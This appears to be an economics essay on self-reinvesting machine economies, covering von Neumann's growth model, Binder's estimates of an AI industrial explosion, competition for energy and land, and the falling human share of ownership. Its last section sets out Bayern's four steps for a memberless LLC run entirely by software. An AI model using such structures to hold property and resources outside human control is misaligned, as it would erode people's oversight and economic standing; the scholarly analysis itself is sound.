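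Trade with people would add to demand in a machine economy only if people bought more from the machines than the machines bought from them. People would have to pay for the difference by borrowing or by selling assets such as land. They could add to demand this way for a while, but they would own less and less.

The most developed modern version of the view that investment depends on other buyers treats Kalecki's problem as one the economist Roy Harrod also studied. *Short Note on the Supermultiplier* assumes that firms invest according to the sales they expect. Suppose firms need $5 of equipment for each extra dollar of yearly output, and people buy nothing. Firms that produce $100 of output and expect to grow by 20 percent need $100 of equipment to produce another $20, so they buy everything they make. If their expectation falls to 18 percent, they buy only $90. The other $10 goes unsold,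 and they lower their expectations again.

Outside buyers could solve the problem for that year by buying the remaining 10. But they would have to buy 18 percent more every year, because in this theory output can grow in the long run only as fast as spending that does not depend on expected sales. If outside spending grew by 2 percent a year, growth in the whole economy would settle at 2 percent, and outside buyers would buy 90 percent of its output.

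This argument depends on firms investing in response to expected sales. If some investors expand regardless of how much they expect to sell, their spending counts with that of the outside buyers, and the conclusion no longer follows.

### Von Neumann's model

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how fast an economy could grow if its products were mostly made from one another. He presented his model, which left out expectations, at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945).

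The economy consists of processes. Each takes a list of goods, such as a robot and some fuel, and a year later yields another list, such as steel. A machine that lasts several years fits in as a series of different goods, so that a one-year-old lorry goes into a process and a two-year-old lorry comes out. Four kinds of unknown describe the economy:

- **Intensities:** how much of each process the economy runs. An intensity of zero means that nobody uses it.
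- **Prices:** what each good is worth compared with the others.
- **The expansion factor, α:** how many times larger every intensity is from one year to the next. An α of 1.2 means growth of 20 percent.
- **The interest factor, β:** what a lender gets back after a year for each unit lent. A β of 1.2 means interest of 20 percent.

Two rules tie them together. The economy cannot use more of a good than it has:

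output of each good ≥ α × amount of it that went in as input

If there is more than enough of a good, its price is zero. And competition leaves no profit beyond interest:

value of a process's output ≤ β × value of its inputs

If a process earns less than this, nobody runs it.

To simplify the problem, von Neumann assumed constant returns, so that doubling every input doubles the output. He also assumed that land, labour and other natural factors can expand without limit. Kurz and Salvadori (2004) point out in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu* that the model therefore includes natural resources but treats them as plentiful. Workers receive the necessities of life, which count as inputs just as fuel does, and all remaining income goes back into production.

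Von Neumann proved that such an economy always has at least one solution, and that in every solution α equals β. Proving that a solution exists took advanced topology, but the reason for the equality is simple. Goods in surplus have no price and loss-making processes do not run, so neither affects the total value of inputs or output. For everything that remains, both rules hold exactly. Added up over the whole economy, they give:

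α = β = total value of output / total value of inputs

This common factor is also the fastest steady growth the technology allows. If it is less than 1, the processes use up more than they make and the economy shrinks.

### Robots and steel

A loop with two processes can show how this works. One robot in the mines produces 1.44 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out. The factories take a year to turn one tonne of steel into one robot. Ore and energy are free, and no people are involved.

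Suppose the economy starts with 100 robots and 120 tonnes of steel. A year later, the robots have mined 144 tonnes and the steel has become 120 robots. There is 20 percent more of both, in the same proportions, so the process can repeat the next year on a larger scale.

Prices in this economy are also consistent. If a robot costs as much as 1.2 tonnes of steel, a mine that buys one gets back 1.44 tonnes, and a factory that buys a tonne of steel gets a robot worth 1.2 tonnes, so both earn a return of 20 percent. At the end of the year, the mines hold 144 tonnes of steel and the factories hold robots worth the same amount. They exchange the two, leaving nothing unsold.

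If people take 10 percent of all output for themselves, 108 robots and 129.6 tonnes remain, and growth falls to 8 percent. Interest is still 20 percent, so the two rates are no longer equal. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains how the economist Michio Morishima generalised this:

growth rate = interest rate × share of profit reinvested

The economy started with goods worth 240 tonnes of steel and ended with goods worth 288, a profit of 48 tonnes, or 20 percent. People took 28.8 tonnes, which was a tenth of output but 60 percent of the profit. They reinvested the other 40 percent of the profit, so the economy grew by 8 percent. It would not grow if people took a sixth of output, which is the whole profit, and it would shrink if they took more.

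In 20 years, an economy growing at 20 percent a year becomes 38 times as large, while one growing at 8 percent becomes less than five times as large. At the faster rate, 100 robots would become more than 8 billion within a century, so ore and energy could not stay free for long.

Von Neumann's model answers the objection that a loop of machines making machines must leave something unsold, because it shows that such a loop is consistent. But Von Neumann did not prove that the loop is stable, meaning that it would recover from a disturbance, or that anyone would have a reason to start it. He noted that he had "eliminated all monetary complications", which included most of what worried Kalecki.

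### When the proportions are wrong

The robot loop is in fact easy to upset. Suppose it starts with 100 tonnes of steel instead of 120:

| | Right proportions | People take 10 percent | Too little steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 robots, 120 tonnes | 100 robots, 120 tonnes | 100 robots, 100 tonnes |
| After 1 year | 120 robots, 144 tonnes | 108 robots, 130 tonnes | 100 robots, 144 tonnes |
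| After 2 years | 144 robots, 173 tonnes | 117 robots, 140 tonnes | 144 robots, 144 tonnes |
| After 3 years | 173 robots, 207 tonnes | 126 robots, 151 tonnes | 144 robots, 207 tonnes |

In the last column, the number of robots stays the same one year and rises by 44 percent the next. Growth still averages 20 percent a year, but the imbalance persists because every robot goes to the mines and every tonne of steel goes to the factories. Somebody would have to hold back some steel to correct it.

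Profits also swing. After the first year, the mines exchange 144 tonnes of steel for only 100 robots, so they are no larger than at the start, while the factories' steel has grown by 44 percent. The following year, the mines gain 44 percent and the factories gain nothing. This is Bukharin's swing, in which a shortage at one end matches a surplus at the other.

In an economy without debt, such swings might do little harm, since both sides grow equally over two years. But suppose the mines had borrowed at the normal interest rate of 20 percent to buy their first 100 robots. After a year they would owe the equivalent of 120 robots but have only 100. They could default even though they had produced as much steel as they planned and sold all of it. If the lender closed the mines, the factories would have no steel the following year.

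Credit can also prevent this. A lender who knew that the mines would gain 44 percent the next year would wait to be repaid. But credit may fail if lenders cannot tell a temporary imbalance from a business that will never pay, or if they need their own money back. Such lenders may also hold on to cash after a few defaults. All producers could then lose sales at once, which Bukharin thought impossible in a closed loop.

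### Investors with a fixed drive to expand

The difficulty Kalecki raises is that capitalists can decide to invest less. Kurz and Salvadori borrow the phrase "mere investing machines" to describe the people who receive interest in von Neumann's model and reinvest all of it. Real machines with a fixed goal of expansion might behave the same way. Whether they would remove Kalecki's difficulty depends on exactly how that goal is defined.

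The simplest rule for machine firms is to spend all their revenue on new equipment immediately. Suppose the firms sell one another goods worth 100 a year, and then a few of them set aside 5 as a reserve. Sales fall to 95, and the firms spend 95 the next year. The slump gets no worse, because no firm cuts its spending by more than its revenue has fallen. But it continues unless prices fall or someone spends the reserve.

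A machine could instead follow a rule to expand by 7 percent a year regardless of its sales. Its orders would then hold up in a slump and keep its suppliers in business, as a steady outside buyer's would. However, in a bad year it would have to spend more than it earned, so it would need savings or a loan. If it kept building mines when the economy was short of factories, it would also worsen the imbalance.

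The third possibility is a machine that tries to become as large as it can in the long run and works out for itself how to do so. It most closely resembles the resource-gathering agents in Korinek's argument. Because money is also a resource, such a machine could hold it instead of investing it, and would do better to wait if it already had idle equipment or expected robots to be cheaper next year. If many machines did this, they could cause Kalecki's slump just as human investors do. A fixed drive to expand therefore solves the problem only if the machines keep investing even when waiting would make them larger in the long run.

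Coordination is a more promising solution. Tugan-Baranovsky wrote that supply would never exceed demand if those in charge knew all the demand and could move labour and capital freely. One machine agent that owned both the mines and the factories would not need to sell its steel, so it could not run short of customers, though it could still misjudge how much of each good to produce. Separate agents might also avoid a shortage of demand by sharing their plans, or because they were copies of one program and expected one another to invest, although copies might also all stop investing at the same time.

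A slump would not necessarily end a machine economy. A loop that has stopped growing still has to replace worn-out equipment, as Korinek's 400 machines do. In Kalecki's 1933 model of the business cycle, owners keep up part of their consumption in bad times, which limits how far profits fall. Machines that maintained themselves before doing anything else could have a similar effect, as long as they could pay for the maintenance.

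### Who would have a reason to start

A loop can be consistent, and even stable, without anyone wanting to set it up. The economist Branko Milanovic doubts that anyone would invest in one if Marx was right about profit. Marx held that only human labour creates surplus value, the source of profit. As Milanovic, in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, explains, the rate of profit is then:

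s / (c + v)

In Marxian terms, the rate of profit is surplus value divided by total spending on equipment, materials and wages. If equipment and materials cost 100, wages are 1 and surplus value is twice wages, the rate is about 2 percent. If surplus value stays at twice wages, profit approaches zero as wages do, and capitalists stop investing.

The robot loop pays no wages and still makes a 20 percent profit. The profit comes from processes that produce more than they use up, regardless of who or what does the work. Tugan-Baranovsky had already drawn this conclusion against Marx, and Luxemburg objected to it. So there can still be a reason to invest when there are no workers. But the profit consists of robots and steel, so an investor must either want those or be able to exchange them for something else.

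Growth theory gives people with ordinary wants a reason to run such a loop for a long time. Zalai (2004), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, describes the turnpike property, by which an economy that aims to have as much as possible at a distant date does best to spend most of the time close to von Neumann's path of fastest growth, wherever it starts and finishes. Similarly, a driver on a long trip may go out of the way to reach a motorway and leave it only near the end. If the owners of the robot loop reinvested everything for 20 years and then took 10 percent of output, they would from then on receive about eight times as much each year as if they had taken 10 percent from the start.

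For most of those 20 years, their economy would look the same as one that was never going to serve anyone. Its only link to human purposes would be the owners' power to stop reinvesting later.

Their plan would not guarantee that people had food in the meantime. Von Neumann's proof that there is only one growth rate requires every good to be an input or an output of every process. Robots and steel meet this condition, but food would not if robots and steel could be made without it. Suppose that growing food takes robots and seed, and each harvest is 10 percent larger than the seed that went into it. The economy can then grow steadily either by 20 percent a year without producing food or by 10 percent a year with food. In the second case, robots are so plentiful that their price is zero.

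Zalai argues that economists should rule out solutions in which consumption has no value, because no economy could sustain them for long. That is right as long as production needs workers, who have to eat. A production loop that needs no workers could sustain such a solution, and investors who cared only about growth would choose it because growth would be faster.

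## How fast machines could multiply and what energy and materials they would use

The 20 percent annual growth in the robot and steel example comes from invented numbers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, does a similar calculation with real numbers in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder estimates that if machines did all the work in the United States and reinvested everything they made, output could double about once a year. It now doubles every few decades.

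If machines multiplied that fast, they would compete more with people for electricity, land and metals, because the supply of some of these could not grow as quickly.

### Calculating the growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

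The calculation uses US tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries and show, for example, how many cents of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Binder combines them with official figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how quickly these wear out. Adding public roads, water systems and power companies brings the total stock to about $34 trillion.

If there were only one industry, its fastest growth rate would be:

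growth rate = (1 − a − d) / k

Suppose that for each dollar of yearly output, an industry uses up 50 cents of inputs (a), spends 10 cents replacing worn-out equipment (d), and needs $1 worth of equipment (k). That leaves 40 cents of each dollar for new equipment, so the industry grows by 40 percent a year. With 398 industries, the calculation must also find the mix in which they can all grow at the same rate without running short of one another's products. That shared rate is the von Neumann growth rate.

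Growth depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. If the industry in the example ran its equipment twice as long each week, and wear depended only on age, each dollar of output would need half as much equipment and half as much replacement, and growth would rise from 40 to 90 percent. In Binder's results with free labour, the growth rate is 0.61 a year if plants keep their present hours and 1.38 if they never stop. The rate is 0.85 in Binder's main case, which assumes "emergency" utilisation, the most that plants could produce in a crisis by running day and night with pauses for maintenance.

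### From free labour to an economy with consumers

Binder then adds costs and delays one at a time, and finally human consumption:

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 70 times |
| + cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 52 times |
| + costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 33 times |
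| + delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 19 times |
| + human consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 5 times |

These rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at a rate of 0.85 per year becomes 2.3 times as large in a year. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.

Robots and computers make little difference because they cost little compared with the value of the work they do. Binder assumes that a robot body would cost $30,000 if factories made as many robots as cars. Working round the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, would replace about 130 workers.

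If robots and computing each cost ten times as much, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. A tenfold increase may be too small a test, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if computing cost a thousand times as much, but expects such costs to fall quickly.

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials tied up in a half-built factory could have been used to expand production elsewhere. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since materials arrive throughout construction, a six-month average wait means the building takes a year to finish. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. If the average wait for buildings were two years, that change alone would cut the growth rate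 from 0.79 to 0.49.

The last step asks how much people would choose to consume. Binder uses a standard formula for the best balance between consuming now and having more later:

growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here g is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If ρ is about 0.1 and η is about 1.5, a g of 0.59 gives Binder's figure of 0.32. People then consume a little under half of the surplus, and their consumption also doubles every 26 months.

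Like Pueyo, Binder expects competition to push countries and firms to reinvest heavily. If two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after about two years.

The results do not seem to be peculiar to the United States. With free labour and present working hours, coarser data for rich countries give an average rate of 0.54, the same as the US figure from those data. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39.

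### What the fastest-growing economy would make

An economy growing at the maximum rate would make no consumer goods, because no industry needs them as inputs. Most of its output would be buildings, machines and metal:

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Metal production | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
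| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The shares use today's prices, which would change a great deal, so the direction of each change in share is more reliable than its size. Few of the machines would do mental work. The fastest growth comes from automating excavators, cranes and assembly lines, and does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters.

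### Oil, copper and solar panels

Minerals get harder to extract as miners use up the best deposits. Binder represents this by raising the amount of equipment that mines and wells need. If every mine and well needed twice as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.70, the figure in the table. If they needed ten times as much, it would fall to 0.32, mostly because of oil and gas. Metals have a much smaller effect, since mining them is a small part of the economy and iron ore is plentiful.

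Copper would limit growth more than any other metal that industry uses in bulk. Its ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly another 800 million tonnes, which known reserves could just about supply. An economy five times today's size would need about 3,200 million tonnes more than is in use now. That exceeds the amount geologists have identified, but not the total they expect to exist.

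When rock contains less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper no longer forms separate grains of ore and is bound within the ordinary rock. Extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore. Binder thinks aluminium would replace most copper before miners had to use such rock. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable that carries the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

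Oil would run short much sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that increasing it fivefold would use at least 2,500 billion. At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy would grow fivefold in less than three years. Gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size and coal a larger one still, but burning so much of either would badly damage the climate.

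An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar farms and nuclear plants take a lot of equipment for each unit of power. Using cost projections for 2030, before any allowance for delays or costlier ore, Binder finds:

| Energy source | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas five times as equipment-intensive | 0.58 | 14 months |
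| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

The main estimate of 0.59 is probably too high for an economy that stopped burning oil and gas. Binder intends the step from 0.79 to 0.70 to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but in these results the switch alone lowers the rate to 0.50 or less. The solar figure is also generous, as one reader pointed out, because four hours of storage will not get a power grid through the night. Binder agreed that more storage would be necessary and could be expensive.

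### How long the first doubling would take

The United States could not grow at these rates immediately, because it has too much capacity in industries such as restaurants and too little in industries such as machine-tool manufacturing. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the quickest transition from today's mix of industries to the fastest-growing one, assuming that everything people now consume remains available.

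Machinery and metal production could double within months. Electricity and other utilities would be the slowest important industries to double, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Without delays, and with plants running at emergency hours, their output would double in 2.4 years. With realistic construction times, it would take about four years. If people also consumed half of output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the next another 2.3. The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

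Only a small part of the economy would have to participate at first. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into fully automated factories that reinvest all their own output. Total output would double in about five years if that share were 13 percent, and in about twelve if it were 0.1 percent. To prevent this growth, ore owners who refused to sell, as Murphy imagines, would therefore have to stop even a few determined investors, because persuading most people to consume more would not be enough.

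Breaking up people's existing buildings and equipment for reuse would bring the first doubling forward by a few months at most, partly because much of the spare stock is housing, which is of little use to a factory. During that doubling, reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output would not speed up growth, because the industries that make equipment could not expand any faster. The pressure on human consumption would be greater later, once those industries were large enough to use all the output.

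### Chips, missing workers and missing buyers

Some readers doubted that chip production could keep up. Chip factories are among the most complicated that people build, and one reader thought they might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the economy's equipment, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building many more factories than it needed. The reader was not convinced that money could solve the problem. Binder conceded that the tables might not show a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Such a bottleneck seems especially likely for the machines that print the most advanced chips, since very few firms make them.

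Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also expect limits. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, they conclude that a shortage of skilled people will hold back chip production over the next decade, though it could still expand a great deal. This shortage would delay an automated economy, but it would no longer be a limit if machines could do the skilled work, as Binder assumes.

Perhaps a few tasks will always need people. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if nearly anyone can learn the remaining task. If it takes ten years of training, or if few people want to do it, labour would run short much earlier.

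Another reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day" and argued that, as long as people stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as their wants. A second reader compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where it makes no difference whether the local animals want the output. Even if people stayed in control, they might want unlimited production for an arms race or to remake the world according to an ideology. The first reader accepted that this could happen but did not see it as the normal continuation of today's economy.

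The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) takes the objection further and predicts that if owners spent all their income on more equipment, profits would collapse, with a result like China's empty cities. The robot loop shows that this need not happen if the proportions are right. But Binder's calculation assumes a planner instead of markets and omits money and debt, so it does not solve Kalecki's problem of why separate firms would invest enough.

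The Foundation's essay also cites research showing that new ideas are getting harder to find, so the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which AI speeds up science forever, but it does not apply to Binder's estimate, which assumes no new ideas beyond those needed for full automation.

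### A ceiling only for today's methods

Binder's rates are the fastest an economy could sustain if every industry kept using its 2017 methods, but better methods would raise the limit. Factories without people would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and an economy that doubled every year would have little use for machines built to last 30 years. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that changes like these, using only technology that already exists or once existed, would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

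Some of the gain comes from going back to old methods. The maximum growth rate the US economy could reach if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with equipment, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each dollar of output. If robots made labour cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple machinery could be a better investment than a modern one with five.

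Physics would allow even faster growth. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) noted that solar panels now take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, while duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) argues that Binder's work shows rapid growth is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Binder gives no date for full automation and says that forecasts of slow growth may be right if it never comes. Epoch AI's 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Actual growth has been slower so far, with the world's stock of robots most recently taking six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Those robots could not build one another without human help, so their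 growth is little evidence of how fast robots that can would multiply.

### What people and machines would compete for

High prices would threaten human needs well before geological limits did. In Binder's model of the transition, people keep their present consumption because the planner must provide it. Without that rule, the planner would stop making necessities. A market has no such rule, so people would keep their electricity and food only if they could pay for them.

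Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Electricity may be the hardest to share, because its supply would take about four years to double while some industries that use it could double within months. The owners of early robots could pay far more for power than most households can. A robot and the computers that control it would use about 1.4 kilowatt-hours per hour of work. If that work were worth $30, the owner could pay around $20 a kilowatt-hour and roughly break even, which is 100 times a household price of 20 cents. The gap would narrow as robots became common and the price of their work fell.

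Households would still have electricity despite such bidding if they had income from the same boom or if a regulator set their rates separately. Their bills also depend on who pays for new power lines and power stations. If a utility spreads the cost of a data centre's connection over all its customers, household bills can rise even if the data centre has its own generators. If the data centre pays for its connection and keeps buying power for many years, it may help cover the cost of a grid that households also use. A rise in bills therefore does not by itself show that machines are outbidding people for electricity.

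Binder's calculation includes the cost of buildings, pipes and treatment works, but it sets no limit on the land they stand on or the water that flows through them. In Korinek's terms, it leaves out most of the fixed factor. The omission may not change the growth rate much at first, since solar farms can go in deserts and factories can recycle water. But we cannot tell from Binder's growth rates whether people could still afford land near a city or water for crops in a dry region.

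Households and machines can share metals more easily than power. Households already own a good deal of copper in their wiring and appliances, and they can reuse it. Aluminium can also substitute for copper, which roughly limits how high copper's price can rise.

If people got a reasonable share of the output, everyone would soon have plenty. Binder estimates that giving the whole world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which an automated economy could reach within a decade or so. Whether the machines would be used for this is a political question, because they could equally well make weapons.

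Waste heat would also eventually limit growth. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If energy use doubled every 26 months, it would rise a thousandfold in 22 years, and the waste heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by roughly ten degrees Celsius, even without any greenhouse gas emissions. Solar power would add less heat, since much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Machines might tolerate such temperatures or move into space, but people and their crops could not survive them.

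### Whether digital output would use fewer materials

Machines might compete less with people for materials if most of what they produced were digital. A better program or a new design can be worth a great deal and use hardly any metal, so the value of output might grow without an increase in the use of materials.

AI has become much more efficient, but its computing capacity has still grown rapidly. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the US AI industry's computing capacity grew by over 200 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while its quality-adjusted output grew by over 2,000 percent a year. Output per unit of capacity therefore rose about sevenfold each year. Spending on computing capacity rose by over 140 percent a year. Electricity use must have grown more slowly than capacity, since newer chips do more computing per watt. The estimates cover an investment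 boom, and growth may require less additional hardware once the industry matures.

Economists call it decoupling when GDP grows faster than resource use. In relative decoupling, the total use of energy and materials still grows, but more slowly than GDP. In absolute decoupling, it falls while GDP rises.

A simple identity shows how hard this is for a fast-growing economy:

resource use = population × output per person × resources per unit of output

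If output grows by 2 percent a year, as in many rich countries, and resources per unit of output fall by 3 percent a year, total resource use falls by about 1 percent a year. If output grows by 38 percent a year, as it does at Binder's rate of 0.32, resource use grows by about 34 percent a year even with the same efficiency gains. To keep resource use level, resources per unit of output would have to fall by 28 percent a year.

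Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, summarise and agree with research doubting that even slow-growing economies can achieve absolute decoupling. Some of the studies find that efficiency gains lead to more production, which uses up the resources saved. Others conclude that decoupling will not cut emissions quickly enough, and two found no real-world evidence for it. The claim that decoupling is too slow is easier to defend than the claim that it never happens, because some countries, including Britain, have cut their carbon emissions substantially while growing. Emissions are also easier to reduce than total material use, since a country can replace coal with wind but still needs materials to build houses.

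Terry-Doyle and Barrett also give a physical argument, which goes back to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. All production uses concentrated energy and materials and produces waste, and the supply of sunlight and minerals is finite, so the world economy cannot grow forever. This argument is convincing for steel and robots but less clear for software, because there may be no fixed limit to how valuable people can find a given amount of computation.

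Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic and point out that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people became more efficient, found substitutes and improved their mining. Both sides can be right about the past, because better mining ends a shortage by extracting more. An economy can therefore overcome every shortage while its use of materials keeps rising.

Building a digital economy would mean slower physical growth. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up 0.5% of output, while construction, machinery and metals make up about 50%. If firms or countries compete for the largest industrial base, those that turn to software will fall behind those that build more steelworks.

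## Whether people would keep their share of ownership

Owners who spend their profits fall behind owners who reinvest them. Once people no longer earn wages, they must spend part of their wealth to live, while machines that own property might reinvest everything. The human ownership share, the fraction of productive wealth whose returns people can claim, could then fall even if no one takes people's property.

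### Sharma's ownership theorem

Sahil Sharma's ownership theorem gives the rate of this decline. In general:

growth rate of people's share = return on wealth − people's consumption rate − growth rate of all wealth

The consumption rate is the fraction of their wealth that people use up each year. In von Neumann's model, the interest rate equals the growth rate when the economy grows as fast as it can. These two rates then cancel, so people's share of wealth falls at the consumption rate. If people own half of all wealth and consume 3 percent of theirs a year, their share falls to a quarter in about 23 years (0.69 divided by 0.03), whether the return is 5 percent or 50 percent.

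This slightly overstates the speed, because people's own consumption slows the growth of total wealth. If machines reinvest everything, the ratio of people's wealth to machines' wealth falls by 3 percent a year. After 23 years people would own half as much as machines, or a third of the total, and their share would reach a quarter after about 37 years. The theorem becomes more accurate as the human share gets smaller.

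The share machines start with matters more than this correction. If machines own nothing, they have nothing to reinvest, and people keep everything however much they consume. If machines began with a thousandth of all wealth and people consumed 3 percent of their own wealth a year, it would take 230 years for machines to own half of the total.

But people might consume much faster than that in a boom. In Binder's main case, human consumption lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, so people use up about 27 percent of their wealth annually. Machines that reinvested everything would then go from owning a thousandth of all wealth to owning half of it in 26 years. Binder's calculation doesn't include rival owners, though, and people who saw machines catching up might decide to save more.

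### What a stable share requires

People keep their share if their wealth grows at least as fast as the total:

return − consumption rate ≥ growth rate of all wealth

With a return of 20 percent and growth of 15 percent, people could consume 5 percent of their wealth a year and still keep their share of ownership. Growth is lower than the return when owners consume some of their profits, as in Morishima's version of the model on the HET Website. If owners on average consume a quarter of a 20 percent return, the economy grows by 15 percent.

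People keep their share of ownership only if they consume no larger a fraction of their wealth than the average owner, human or machine. If the machines consume nothing, any human consumption reduces the human share. But a machine with a goal might well spend on it. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems would use computing power in ways that added nothing to its wealth. If it spent 5 percent of its wealth a year this way while people consumed 3 percent of theirs, the human share would rise.

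The theorem applies to any owners who save more than others, so it also applies among people. Trammell and Patel, for example, forecast that patient investors will come to own most wealth. Suppose half of human wealth belongs to people who consume 5 percent of their wealth a year and half to people who consume 1 percent. The average rate is 3 percent at first but falls to about 1.5 percent after 50 years, because by then the frugal group owns nearly nine tenths of human wealth. People would keep a larger share of all wealth, including the machines', than if everyone had consumed 3 percent, but most people would own little of that share.

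People might also earn less on their wealth than machines do. Trammell and Ho mention that only large investors may be able to buy into private firms. If ordinary savers earned 10 percent while machines earned 20, and people consumed 3 percent of their wealth a year, their wealth would halve relative to the machines' in about five years. Wages or public payments would help people keep their share, because they could consume without drawing on their capital.

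### When a smaller share would make people poorer

People's living standards can rise rapidly even as their share of ownership falls. If wealth earns a return of 20 percent a year and people consume 3 percent of theirs, their wealth still grows by 17 percent a year. After 23 years they would be about 50 times as rich and consume 50 times as much, while the machines' wealth would have grown a hundredfold. People would be far better off in terms of goods that factories can make more of.

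Land is different, because the amount each buyer gets depends on what the others can pay. Suppose the supply of land is fixed, people and machines start with equal wealth, and both spend the same fraction of it on rent. At first people get half the land. After 23 years they get a third, even though they could buy 50 times as many robots as at the start. Energy would be somewhere between land and robots, since its supply can grow.

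This loss would fall mainly on people who rent. A family that owns its house and garden keeps them no matter how rich the machines become, as long as it can pay the taxes and does not sell. Owners of mines and farmland would gain from the bidding. But selling land is an easy way to pay for consumption, and a family that sold might never be able to afford it again.

Trammell and Ho raise the risk that, in a world of self-replicating drones, the wealthiest could easily use their resources to gain undue political influence. Relative wealth would then matter even to people whose consumption had grown fiftyfold, because whoever made the laws could change the property rights and taxes that their consumption depended on.

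### Who could own the rest

People's share of ownership can fall only if something other than a person owns the rest. An AI system cannot own property directly in the United States. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that the law there does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties of their own.

Software can sometimes control money without legally owning it. Bayern (2014) pointed out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin lets a program do business on its own account, with no bank and no financial tie to an existing person. But a program that merely controls a digital wallet cannot register title to land or sue a supplier who cheats it, so it needs a legal entity that can do these things if it is to join the wider economy.

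Pueyo expects organisations without owners to outgrow firms that pay households. Charities already have no owners, but today people run them and sit on their boards. Whether a company with no people in it can hold property is an open legal question.

### Companies without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that it can, under statutes already in force. The vehicle is the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, or members, are not personally liable for its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its internal rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

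1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The software still isn't a legal person, but the LLC is, so it can buy a house, sign a contract or sue while the software makes every decision. The LLC would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. Bayern, Burri and colleagues examined similar structures in German, Swiss and British law in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

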